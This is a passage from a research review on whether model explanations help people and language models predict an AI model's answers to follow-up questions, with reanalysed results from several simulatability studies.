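No explanation clearly improved people's guesses. The result for the logistic regression is the most informative, because its word weights are what the model uses and so are a completely faithful explanation. Some of the difficulty must be arithmetic, since nobody can add up the weights of a whole review in their head. The linear imitation agreed with BERT on 88.2% of the reviews collected for it, so word weights do carry a lot of information about BERT's verdicts. The measure may also understate learning, because Arora and colleagues pooled guesses from training and testing, and people made their earliest guesses before they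 had seen many explanations.

Editing a review to change the model's verdict requires less understanding of the model than guessing the verdict does. A participant who has learned that a certain word makes a review look fake can delete it without knowing how the other words combine to affect the verdict. With the list of 40 words, people flipped 31.6% of BERT's test verdicts, compared with 12.4% in the control group, so they had learned something true about BERT that did not show in their guesses. Arora and colleagues also describe a small benefit of the logistic regression's weights on test reviews as statistically significant, but the interval in their table, −0.2 to 6.0 points of model confidence, includes zero.

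They report no ratings of the explanations, but they did record which words people edited. If people had ignored the highlights, about 20% of their edits would have fallen on the top fifth of highlighted words. With LIME, 67.2% of first substitutions fell on those words, more than with any other method, yet LIME did not help people flip even one more review on average. As with the students' ratings, how seriously people took an explanation was a poor predictor of how much it helped them.

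People may also invent a meaning for highlights they cannot interpret. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), some participants who saw only the predictive words made up explanations with no basis in the model's behaviour, and these explanations varied between participants. When a language model suggested broader patterns behind the words, eight participants began to reason about those patterns instead of single words.

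### GPT-4 and seven kinds of follow-up question

Hase and Bansal's students and Arora's crowdworkers had to interpret scores and highlights. In the study with the robot, Hong and Roth gave people explanations in ordinary prose, written by GPT-4 either before or after its answer. The starter questions came from StrategyQA. The participants were 28 student volunteers, from bachelor's to doctoral level, with advanced English. Eighteen called themselves very familiar with language models, but only two had in-depth knowledge of research on explanations.

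Hong and Roth suspected that the benefit of an explanation depends on how the experimenter writes the follow-up questions, so they paired each of 50 starter questions with seven follow-ups. Three came from language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. The prompt asked for a question whose answer one could confidently guess from the answer to the starter question. The other four came from controlled edits, inspired by the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation:

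- A presupposition flip changes a condition so that the correct answer should reverse. After asking whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan, it asks whether it still would if the sea were 4,000 metres higher.
- Lexical substitution replaces a key term with a related one. "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" becomes a question about a sports car.
- Scalar adjustment strengthens or weakens a word of degree, so that "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"
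- Contextualisation adds one or two relevant facts to the question.

The next table shows how often people predicted GPT-4's answer correctly. Its last column shows how often a follow-up changed the model's answer in the full set from which Hong and Roth took their 50 questions.

| Source of the follow-up | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Follow-ups that changed the answer |
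|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 52% |
| presupposition flip | 0.36 | 0.40 | 53% |
| contextualisation | 0.76 | 0.82 | 35% |
| lexical substitution | 0.76 | 0.80 | 40% |
| scalar adjustment | 0.82 | 0.84 | 40% |
| all | 0.614 | 0.634 | – |

The kind of follow-up question affected people's accuracy far more than the explanation did. People did well on the three sets where the model usually repeated its first answer. Their accuracy was between 46% and 58% on the three sets that language models had written, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and only 36% on presupposition flips. The instructions suggested expecting the same answer when the conditions were the same and the opposite answer when they were reversed. That rule works well for a slightly reworded question but badly for presupposition flips if GPT-4 sticks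 to its answer after the condition has changed.

### Two points of accuracy

Fifty starter questions with seven follow-ups each make 350 predictions per phase, so the rise in accuracy from 0.614 to 0.634 is a gain of seven correct predictions, from 215 to 222. Hong and Roth also write that they evaluated 100 questions of each type, which may count both phases. If they meant 100 different questions, the gain would be 14 predictions out of 700.

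No confidence interval is reported, but a rough calculation suggests that a gain of seven correct predictions out of 350 is weak evidence. Its strength depends on how many predictions the explanations corrected and how many they spoiled. Suppose they changed a tenth of the 350, correcting 21 and spoiling 14. If each change had been equally likely to help or to hurt, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 30% of the time. For 42 corrected and 28 spoiled out of 700, the figure is about 12%. With 350 predictions, a gain of seven would be significant at the 5% level only if the explanations had spoiled at most one prediction. Each participant also made several predictions, which are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

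The gain could therefore be due to chance. An experiment in which explanations change a tenth of predictions would need roughly 2,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two points. A large benefit across all the questions looks unlikely, but a small benefit, no benefit and slight harm all fit the data.

Hong and Roth do not report the human results separately for chain-of-thought rationales and post-hoc explanations, so we also cannot tell from the study which kind helps people predict better. Separate results would have settled little. If half of the 350 predictions had been made with each kind, and explanations had again changed a tenth of them, the two gains in accuracy would have had to differ by nearly 7 percentage points to be statistically significant.

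### Why confidence rose so much more

Before each prediction, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they could work out the robot's answer, with 4 meaning "confident" and 5 "very confident". Their average rating rose from 3.21 without explanations to 4.38 with them, about two-thirds of the gap between the first rating and the top of the scale. Accuracy rose by only about a twentieth of the gap to 100%, and with explanations participants still got over a third of the questions wrong.

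Part of the rise in confidence may come from seeing the questions twice, since everyone saw them first without explanations and then with them. A control group that saw the questions twice without explanations would have shown how large this effect was.

The instructions may have contributed too. The written guidelines described the explanation in Phase 2 as the robot's reasoning "for the follow-up question", but the explanation on the example screen was for the starter question. The starter question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the robot had answered no. The follow-up was whether they could if modified to the size, shape and weight of standard pins. The explanation was that Oscars have the wrong shape and weight, and it ended "So the answer is no." A participant who took this for the robot's reasoning about the modified Oscars would have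 confidently predicted "no", whatever the robot answered. Hong and Roth do not report whether anyone made this mistake.

Even with these reservations, the gap is a reason not to ask people whether an explanation helped them, because someone who feels much more certain after reading a rationale will probably say that it did.

### When explanations helped and when they distracted

Participants also wrote a sentence or more about how they reached each prediction. According to Hong and Roth, explanations helped most when they included a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question. One explanation mentioned that the American National School Lunch Program gives free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils. A participant concluded that few pupils are guaranteed a lunch at school, and used this to predict the next answer. Without an explanation, people often just assumed that the robot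 would repeat itself.

Explanations were less useful when a follow-up question changed a condition they had not discussed. In one explanation, the answer depended on whether "all conditions align". The follow-up changed the conditions, and the participant wrote that it was unclear whether the robot would still think a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800. GPT-4's reasons might have been accurate for the starter question without settling this. Other explanations only confirmed what people had already predicted. One participant read that the National Zoo in Washington does not currently keep harbour seals and took this as further support for the original guess, which raises confidence without making the prediction more accurate.

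In the most worrying cases, a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the robot would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this example to show how details can sound relevant but not determine the model's next answer. They chose these cases to represent the main patterns and did not count them, so the study does not show how often explanations helped in these ways or distracted people.

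People may have particular trouble with chain-of-thought rationales because they misjudge which steps matter. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people which steps in a model's reasoning had influenced later steps, and compared their answers with the results of experiments that changed the text. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where participants largely agreed, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time. This task differs from predicting the model's next answer, since a reader can learn a useful fact from a rationale without understanding how its steps fit together. But a reader who bases a prediction on the step that seems decisive will often choose the wrong step.

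### People and language models make different predictions

Hong and Roth gave the same questions to two language models as predictors. On the items that people had answered, the predictions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker predictor, matched people's 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. For GPT-4.1, the stronger predictor, the average over the seven sets was 56.6% in both phases.

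Agreement of around 60% is low when there are only two possible answers, because random guesses would agree half the time. If people are right on 63% of questions and a model on 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 55%. The averages also hide large shifts within question types. After the explanations, agreement between people and GPT-4.1 fell from 66% to 48% on contextualised questions and rose from 34% to 60% on presupposition flips. With about 50 questions in each set, some of this is noise, but the explanations do not seem to have affected people and GPT-4.1 in the same way. Language models' average gains in the study's main experiment, between 15 and 32 points, were also much larger than people's, so they are a poor estimate of what people would gain.

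No newer study appears to have asked people to predict a model's answers from chain-of-thought rationales, post-hoc explanations and feature attributions under the same conditions. Hong and Roth compared all three but used only language models as predictors, and they call it an open question how closely the results match human thinking. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, likewise tested attributions and rationales without human participants.

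## Step-by-step against after-the-fact explanations with language models as predictors

Human predictions are slow and expensive to collect, so studies with people rarely have enough data to compare two kinds of explanation. In 2023, Chen and colleagues described their study as the first to test free-form explanations on follow-up questions. They used people as predictors for one task and GPT-4 for another. Later comparisons have mostly used language models.

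### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues score each explanation on precision and generality. Precision is the share of follow-up questions covered by the explanation for which the predictor correctly guesses the model's answer. Generality is one minus the average similarity between those questions.

Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. The explanation implies that the model will also say that sparrows, owls, ostriches and penguins can fly. If it says that the first three can fly but penguins cannot, the explanation's precision is 3/4. The question "Do eagles eat fish?" does not count, because the explanation does not imply an answer to it.

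One way to measure similarity is to divide the number of words two questions share by the number of different words they contain between them, ignoring common words such as "can". "Can sparrows fly?" and "Can owls fly?" share one word out of three. So does every other pair, so the generality is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If the model had explained that eagles have broad wings, a predictor might be able to answer only questions about bald eagles and golden eagles. Those two questions share two words out of four, so the generality would be 0.5, although the precision would probably be perfect. In the experiment, explanations with high generality were neither more nor less precise than others.

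On StrategyQA, three people judged each follow-up question. On the second task, Stanford Human Preferences, the target model had to pick the better of two replies to an online post, and GPT-4 made the predictions instead of people. To justify this, Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with people's, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On StrategyQA, people agreed with each other at 0.504 and with GPT-4 at 0.486, but with GPT-3.5 at only 0.339. On the preference task, GPT-4's agreement with people (0.296) was slightly higher than people's agreement with each other (0.265), but this is weak support for using GPT-4 because people agreed so little.

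The table shows the precision of each kind of explanation.

| Task | Predictor | Target model | Chain-of-thought | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | people | GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| StrategyQA | people | GPT-4 | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| preferences | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 86.3% | 85.2% |
| preferences | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 93.0% | 91.5% |

The largest difference is 2.8 points, in favour of post-hoc explanations. Chen and colleagues write that chain-of-thought was slightly ahead on StrategyQA and slightly behind on preferences, but their table shows the reverse. Either way, the results do not support their conjecture that rationales written before the answer would reveal more about how a model decides.

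It is hard to know how much the explanations helped, because nobody made predictions without them. The target models answered 75.9% of the StrategyQA questions correctly on average. If the follow-ups were about as difficult, a predictor who ignored the explanations and answered every question correctly would have scored about 76%, not far below the average precision of 79.8%. The same strategy would have done much worse on the preference task, where the target models agreed with the human choice only 66.7% of the time and precision averaged 89.0%. But in half of that experiment GPT-4 was predicting its own choices, and it may have relied on its own preferences instead of the explanations.

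Chen and colleagues also asked people how plausible the explanations were. Plausibility and precision had a correlation of 0.012, whereas different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at 0.388. Each precision score is noisy because it is based on only about six follow-up questions. This noise weakens any measured correlation, but a strong relationship would probably still have shown up.

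### Answering more often and answering better

Hong and Roth's experiment with language models as predictors did have a baseline without explanations. It used the same seven kinds of follow-up as their study with people, and the target models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker predictor, the mean gain over that baseline was 30.2 points for chain-of-thought rationales and 31.5 for post-hoc explanations. With GPT-4.1, the stronger predictor, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6 points.

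These gains look enormous next to the two points that people gained, but the language models had an option that people did not. They could say that they were unable to guess, and Hong and Roth counted every such abstention as a wrong prediction. Accuracy is therefore a product:

overall accuracy = share of questions answered × accuracy on the questions answered

The next table applies this to GPT-4's chain-of-thought rationales and the follow-up questions that GPT-4 wrote.

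| Predictor | Explanation | Questions answered | Accuracy on those | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weaker | no | 56.6% | 84.3% | 47.6% |
| weaker | yes | 91.4% | 88.2% | 80.7% |
| stronger | no | 76.8% | 86.0% | 66.0% |
| stronger | yes | 91.9% | 88.1% | 80.9% |

If the weaker predictor had answered 91.4% of the questions with the same accuracy on them as before, its overall accuracy would have been 77.1%. Abstaining less often accounts for about 29 of the 33 points it gained, and for 13 of the stronger predictor's 15. The pattern is similar across all combinations of target model, explanation and follow-up. On average, explanations raised the share of questions answered by 32 points for the weaker predictor and 15 points for the stronger one, while accuracy on the answered questions rose by only two or three points.

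Most of the additional answers were right, so the explanations did more than make the predictors answer more often. But a predictor that abstained might also have been right if it had been forced to guess, as people were. If each abstention in the table is replaced by a coin flip, the gains fall to about 16 points for the weaker predictor and 7 for the stronger.

Contextualised questions, which add relevant facts to the starter question, are a useful check because the stronger predictor answered about 95% of them even without an explanation. When the target model was GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, explanations gave the predictor a gain of only 1.0 to 1.8 points on these questions. A likely reason is that it had very few abstentions left to remove. Hong and Roth suggest instead that there was little room for improvement because average accuracy was already 62.7%, but this seems less likely, since accuracy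 could still have risen by 37 points.

The comparison between the two kinds of explanation is also less reliable than the averages make it look, because some rows in the full results cannot be right. For example, with GPT-4's post-hoc explanations and lexical substitution, the weaker predictor is reported as answering 33.2% of the questions but getting 35.8% of all questions right. Recalculating every accuracy for the weaker predictor from the other two columns gives mean gains of about 28 points for chain-of-thought rationales and 25 for post-hoc explanations, which reverses their order. The one-point difference between the published averages is therefore no evidence that either kind is better. The experiment used only yes-or-no questions, so the near-tie may not hold for other kinds of question.

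### Repeating the starter answer

A predictor without an explanation may assume that the target model will give the same answer again. When given GPT-4's post-hoc explanations, the stronger predictor made this assumption less often on all seven kinds of follow-up, by 3 to 10 points. When GPT-4's starter answer was wrong and a language model had written the follow-up, the drop was 25 to 30 points.

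Hong and Roth see this as a sign that explanations help to correct wrong answers. But the predictor's task is to anticipate the target model's answers, including its mistakes, so abandoning a wrong starter answer helps only if the target model abandons it too. Explanations also did not have this effect for every target. When Llama 3.3 had answered wrongly, its post-hoc explanations made the stronger predictor slightly more likely to repeat the answer on five of the seven kinds of follow-up. The stronger predictor's results for chain-of-thought rationales are hard to interpret because six of the seven pairs of figures for GPT-3.5 are identical to those for GPT-4, probably because of a copying error.

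The predictors used by Mayne and colleagues tended to make the opposite mistake, expecting a change when there was none, and explanations reduced that tendency too. So explanations do not always shift predictions in the same direction.

### Follow-ups from real records

Mayne and colleagues took their follow-ups from existing datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing and employees who leave their jobs, because they wanted ones that a language model had not invented. They had first tried an existing method that changes one characteristic at a time, but it produced unrealistic cases, such as an executive earning less than $3,000 a month and a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40.

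For these six datasets, they chose follow-ups in four steps:

1. They sorted numbers into ranges, such as ages 40 to 50, and removed duplicate records.
2. For each record, they looked for others that differed in at most two characteristics, and skipped it if there were fewer than ten.
3. From these neighbours they built a set that mixed both recorded outcomes, such as patients with and without heart disease, and discarded sets that were too unbalanced.
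4. They turned the records into short descriptions in words.

The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. Its follow-ups keep the same types of people but change the number of each. Each dataset contributed 1,000 pairs of starter and follow-up questions, for a total of 7,000 pairs.

They ran these on 18 target models from five families and averaged the results over five predictors. Every target model's explanations improved the predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 points. As a share of the improvement still possible, the normalised gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, shows how this works. Predictors got 72.50% of its answers right without explanations and 82.05% with them:

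normalised gain = (0.8205 − 0.7250) ÷ (1 − 0.7250) = 0.0955 ÷ 0.2750 ≈ 0.347

Out of 1,000 predictions, 275 were wrong without explanations and about 180 with them, so the explanations reduced the number of errors by roughly a third.

| Target model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Normalised gain | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
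| Qwen3-32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a lower normalised gain than Gemma 3 27B because its answers were easier to predict without explanations. Predictors did about equally well when given either model's explanations. In the Qwen family, larger models had higher gains, but the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini family showed no such trend.

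Knowing the right answers would have been little help to the predictors, unlike on StrategyQA, because on the six datasets with a correct answer, GPT-5.2 was right about 67% of the time and Gemma 3 27B only about half the time. The gains are therefore more convincing evidence that the explanations contained information about how the models decide.

The normalised gain varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the self-driving car dilemmas, where the explanations of several small models made predictions worse (the gain for Gemma 3 12B was −30.4%). The gain was also smaller when the follow-up differed from the starter question in more characteristics.

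### Explanations that mislead every predictor

The last column of the table shows how often all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Such explanations, which Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, made up about 5% to 15% of the total, depending on the model.

In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue and kill four men or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. With the genders swapped, it chose to swerve, so men died in both cases. A reader who relied on this principle would have predicted the second answer wrongly. Each model answered each version only once, so one reversal could be chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 did the same on this question.

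The label "highly misleading" is stronger than the measure supports. The measure requires all five predictors to be wrong with the explanation, but not that any of them would have been right without it. Some of these follow-ups may have been unpredictable, for example because the target model was inconsistent. But five predictors that are each wrong about 18% of the time would almost never all be wrong together if their errors were independent, so the errors must have a common cause, and the explanation is one candidate.

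There was little sign that models were concealing social bias. On the income questions, explanations were about 1.5 times as likely to be highly misleading when the person's education changed as when it stayed the same. Changes in race, sex or age made almost no difference.

A model's stated confidence may help a reader decide which explanations to rely on. When Claude Opus 4.5 reported high confidence, its explanations raised predictors' accuracy by 16.8 points, compared with 8.9 at medium confidence and 2.9 at low confidence. Explanations from the other OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Gemini models also produced larger gains at high than at medium confidence, although these models' confidence did not indicate whether their answers were correct. The smaller open models showed no consistent pattern.

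### Explanations before and after the answer

Mayne and colleagues do not settle whether chain-of-thought or post-hoc explanations are better. They asked the model for a detailed explanation and a list of the most important factors, either before or after its answer. They chose the order at random but do not report separate results for each. Most of the models could also reason privately before writing anything, so even an explanation written after the answer may draw on earlier reasoning.

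The closest they come to comparing the two is a test on the six Qwen models, whose private reasoning was available in full. The explanations written for the user consistently produced larger gains than the raw reasoning. The reasoning averaged 722 words against the explanations' 135, and the predictors may have struggled to find the relevant parts. The models had also been told to name the important factors only in the explanation. The result suggests that a short explanation is easier to use than a full record of the reasoning. It does not isolate the effect of writing before or after the answer, since some of the explanations also came before it.

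### Explanations by other models

Mayne and colleagues found that predictors gained slightly less from explanations by other, sometimes stronger, models than from the target model's own. The table shows the results for the three best models in each family.

| Family of the target model | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
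| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

None of the confidence intervals for the differences includes zero. But predictors given another model's explanation still achieved 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the gain was not specific to the target model.

One example shows what the remaining part might contain. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation was based mainly on her short time at the company, and Sonnet 4.5's on her low salary and junior position for someone of her age and education. In the follow-up, the employee had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors were right when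 they read the target model's own explanation and wrong when they read the other model's.

A model's access to its private reasoning when it explains itself could explain part of this advantage but not all of it, since the Gemma models do not reason privately and GPT-5.2 kept an advantage of 8.9 points with its reasoning switched off. It is also unclear which predictors the comparison used. The main text excludes predictors from the families of both the target model and the model that wrote the explanation, but the formula in the appendix excludes only the latter's family. If the comparison followed the formula, the two columns average over different predictors, which could matter when the differences are so small.

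### Summaries and medical advice

In all these experiments, the target model chose between two answers. When a model writes a summary, nobody can predict its exact words. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested whether an explanation could narrow down what the model would write, using news articles and patients' questions from a Taiwanese health website.

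GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, split each explanation into separate points, such as "key event" and "quotes". A follow-up article counted only if it contained all these points. Precision was the share of the points that also appeared in the tested model's new summary. If an explanation mentioned four points and the summary included three, the precision would be 0.75. For medical questions, the follow-up had to contain the patient details in the explanation, and precision was the share of the explanation's suggestions that the model repeated. In a check where the model could see the original explanation while writing its new output, precision rose to 1.00.

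| Task | Who checked the points | Target model | Chain-of-thought | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| news summaries | people | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| news summaries | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| news summaries | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| news summaries | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.3 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| medical advice | people | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| medical advice | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.48 | 0.66 |
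| medical advice | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| medical advice | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.3 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Post-hoc explanations were more precise than chain-of-thought explanations in all four medical comparisons. For summaries, they were more precise when people did the checking but less precise when GPT-4 Turbo did. The human evaluation covered only 15 explanations of each kind per task, so its result for summaries could easily be due to chance.

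Limpijankit and colleagues attribute the low scores for medical advice to models not following their own explanations, but new details in the follow-up questions could also lower the scores. In their example, someone with chest pain during exercise adds that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement. Good advice would now be different, and a model that changed its advice would lose precision without having misrepresented its reasons. GPT-4 Turbo also split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% of those for summaries, and only 52 of its 90 medical follow-ups contained all the required details.

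The high scores for summaries warrant similar caution. The prompt asked for general explanations that did not reveal the article's topic, and a typical one was that the summary should include the key event, which almost any news summary does. Limpijankit and colleagues had no baseline without explanations, so a precision of 0.8 or 0.9 may largely reflect what a reader would have expected anyway.

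## One experiment with all three kinds of explanation

None of the comparisons so far that used language models as predictors included feature attributions. In June 2026, Hong and Roth tested attributions, chain-of-thought rationales and post-hoc explanations on the same questions, with the same target models and predictor. The predictor did far better with rationales than with post-hoc explanations, although the two had nearly tied in their earlier experiment on StrategyQA.

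### Passages, questions and target models

Hong and Roth grouped the questions in SQuAD 2.0 by passage. For each passage, they picked one question as the starter and drew the follow-up at random from the others, giving 1,204 pairs. The two questions can be only loosely related. In one pair, the starter question asks what the Islamic State proclaimed itself in 2015, and the follow-up asks what type of group it is. The passage answers only the follow-up, with a long description that ends "jihadist extremist militant group". The starter question has no answer in the passage because the group proclaimed itself a caliphate in 2014.

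The target models were Meta's Llama-3-8B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B. Each has 7 to 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and all three are smaller and older than most of the models Mayne and colleagues tested. When writing explanations, the target models had to copy a short answer from the passage or reply "NA" if it contained none. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini predicted each target model's answer to the follow-up, first without an explanation and then with one. Hong and Roth counted a prediction as correct if it matched the target model's answer exactly, apart from small differences in form.

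### From scores to sentences

Hong and Roth computed the attribution scores with L-SHAP, MExGen's variant of SHAP. For a ten-sentence passage, full SHAP needs the target model's output for all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of sentences. If L-SHAP varies only the sentence being scored and the ones directly before and after it, it needs at most eight combinations per sentence, or 80 for the passage.

This shortcut brings back the weakness of leave-one-out. If sentences 1 and 9 both name the inventor, each is always present when L-SHAP scores the other, so both get low scores and a less important sentence may rank first.

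Monteiro Paes and colleagues had tested several attribution methods on SQuAD questions with a small Google model. They removed the highest-scoring words first, up to a fifth of the text, and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. On their summary measure, where higher is better, L-SHAP scored 59.9, the same as leaving out one part at a time. MExGen's version of LIME scored 61.2. On these questions, L-SHAP was no better than the simplest method at finding the important text, although Hong and Roth justify their choice partly by SHAP's theoretical optimality.

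MExGen scores the sentences, selects the top one, and then scores the words within it. Hong and Roth's templates come in three versions, which name the top sentence, the top word, or both. For a fourth version, they had GPT-4o-mini, another OpenAI model, rewrite the selected sentence and word as one fluent sentence.

### The gains

The table shows the prediction gain in percentage points for each target model, with 95% intervals, and the average length of the explanations.

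| Explanation | Words | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chain-of-thought rationale | 33 | +24.0 ± 2.8 | +22.3 ± 2.9 | +18.4 ± 2.7 |
| top sentence | 37 | +16.9 ± 2.8 | +14.7 ± 3.0 | +9.9 ± 2.8 |
| top sentence and top word | 46 | +8.9 ± 2.4 | +8.8 ± 2.5 | +8.1 ± 2.4 |
| post-hoc explanation | 23 | +3.2 ± 1.9 | +4.5 ± 2.1 | +2.8 ± 2.1 |
| fluent rewrite | 31 | +1.7 ± 1.6 | +2.4 ± 1.6 | +2.2 ± 1.4 |
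| top word | 10 | −0.3 ± 1.8 | +0.6 ± 1.8 | −1.1 ± 1.8 |

Hong and Roth do not give intervals, but they do report how many predictions each explanation corrected and spoiled, which is enough to calculate them. If explanations correct *b* predictions out of *n* and spoil *c*, then:

- gain = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n*
- standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

With Llama's rationales, 332 of the 1,204 predictions changed from wrong to right and 43 from right to wrong, a net gain of 24.0 points with a standard error of about 1.5. Rationales' lead over post-hoc explanations is far too large to be due to chance. Rationales also lead on word overlap, the more lenient measure, with gains of 22.4 to 26.7 points, compared with 2.4 to 3.2 for post-hoc explanations.

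The paper does not report how accurate GPT-5-mini was without explanations, so the normalised gain can only be given as a range. Llama's rationales improved the word overlap on 535 questions. Those predictions cannot have been exact matches before, so the starting accuracy was at most 56%. It was at least 4%, because 43 predictions were exact matches only without the rationales. The rationales therefore achieved between 25% and 54% of the possible improvement.

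Length does not explain the ranking. For Qwen, rationales and top sentences both averaged 35.7 words, but the gain from rationales was 7.6 points larger. Llama's rationales and the fluent rewrites of its attributions both averaged about 31 words, but their gains were 24.0 and 1.7 points, respectively. Post-hoc explanations were about a third shorter than rationales, which may have reduced their gain. Hong and Roth mention that some rationales and post-hoc explanations were empty or incomplete, but do not report how many of each.

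### Sentences, single words and rewriting

Unsurprisingly, a single word such as "Arthur" was useless, since the predictor already had the target model's answer, "Arthur Woolf". Naming the top three words instead of one raised the average gain only to 0.6 points.

Adding the top word to the top sentence reduced the gain most for Llama, from 16.9 to 8.9 points. The only change was nine extra words stating which word, such as "Arthur", was the most important part of the sentence. These words may have drawn the predictor's attention back to the starter answer and away from the rest of the sentence, but Hong and Roth did not test why the gain fell.

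Asking people which format they prefer might not have revealed this difference. Monteiro Paes and colleagues surveyed 88 machine learning practitioners and found no significant preference between highlighting only whole sentences and highlighting smaller parts as well. But they asked about summaries, and the participants did not have to make any predictions.

Hong and Roth conclude from the fluent rewrites that fluency does not guarantee a useful explanation. But rewriting also removed information. The original sentence about Woolf included his invention, in 1804, of a way to reduce the heating and cooling of the cylinder. GPT-4o-mini's version kept only his 1805 patent for the engine. Hong and Roth had asked GPT-4o-mini to explain why the target model gave its answer, so it left out facts unrelated to that answer. The follow-up question might depend on those facts. A rewrite that kept every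 fact would be a fairer test of fluency.

### A passage the predictor had not seen

In Hong and Roth's formal description of the task, the predictor sees the passage both times. But the prompts they print contain only the starter question, the target model's answer, the follow-up question and, the second time, the explanation. If these prompts are complete, GPT-5-mini had to predict answers without seeing the passage they were copied from.

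One of their examples fits this reading. The follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. According to the target model's rationale, the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263. Without the rationale, GPT-5-mini predicted 1890, which would be an unlikely guess if it had seen the passage.

If GPT-5-mini did not see the passage, an explanation can raise its accuracy just by quoting the passage, without showing anything about how the target model decides. GPT-5-mini can presumably identify what type of group the Islamic State is, but it cannot predict the exact words the target model will copy, and without those words its prediction will not be an exact match.

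As a check, Hong and Roth put randomly chosen sentences into the same template for Llama and repeated the test three times. The predictor gained an average of 4.5 points from the random sentences, slightly more than the 3.2 points it gained from Llama's post-hoc explanations of its own answers.

The top-ranked sentence gained 12.5 points more than a random one. Hong and Roth take this as evidence that attribution identifies information specific to the model's behaviour. But the top-ranked sentence will often be the one that answers the starter question, and a search for sentences that share words with the question and answer might find it just as well. The follow-up question may well be about the same sentence, because SQuAD 2.0's misleading questions imitate answerable ones. Hong and Roth would have to compare the attribution scores with such a search to show that the scores add information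 about the target model.

Quoting more of the passage helped further. With the top three sentences, the gains were 17.7 points for Llama and 16.4 for each of the other two models. Mistral's gain was only two points below the gain from its rationales.

The instructions for writing explanations also favoured rationales. Hong and Roth told the target models to cite evidence from the passage step by step in their rationales. For post-hoc explanations, they asked for one to three concise sentences on why the answer follows from the passage. The two kinds therefore differed in how much evidence the models had to include, as well as in whether they came before or after the answer. In their experiment with summaries, Limpijankit and colleagues instead threatened the model with heavy penalties for revealing any detail of the document.

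### Predicting when a model will abstain

Explanations may also have helped GPT-5-mini predict when a target model would reply "NA". In the example about the Office of Eastern Medicine, the rationale pointed out that the passage did not mention such an office. GPT-5-mini then changed its prediction from 1890 to "NA", which was the target model's answer.

Another example shows how the same kind of information can mislead. The follow-up question is who was thought to have killed Tugh Temür, a Mongol ruler. According to the rationale, El Temür supposedly poisoned a man named Kusala after a banquet with Tugh Temür. GPT-5-mini had correctly predicted that the target model would answer "El Temür", but changed its prediction to "NA" after reading the rationale. Based on the rationale, "NA" looks like the right answer, since the victim was Kusala. But the target model still answered "El Temür", and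 nothing in the rationale indicated that it would.

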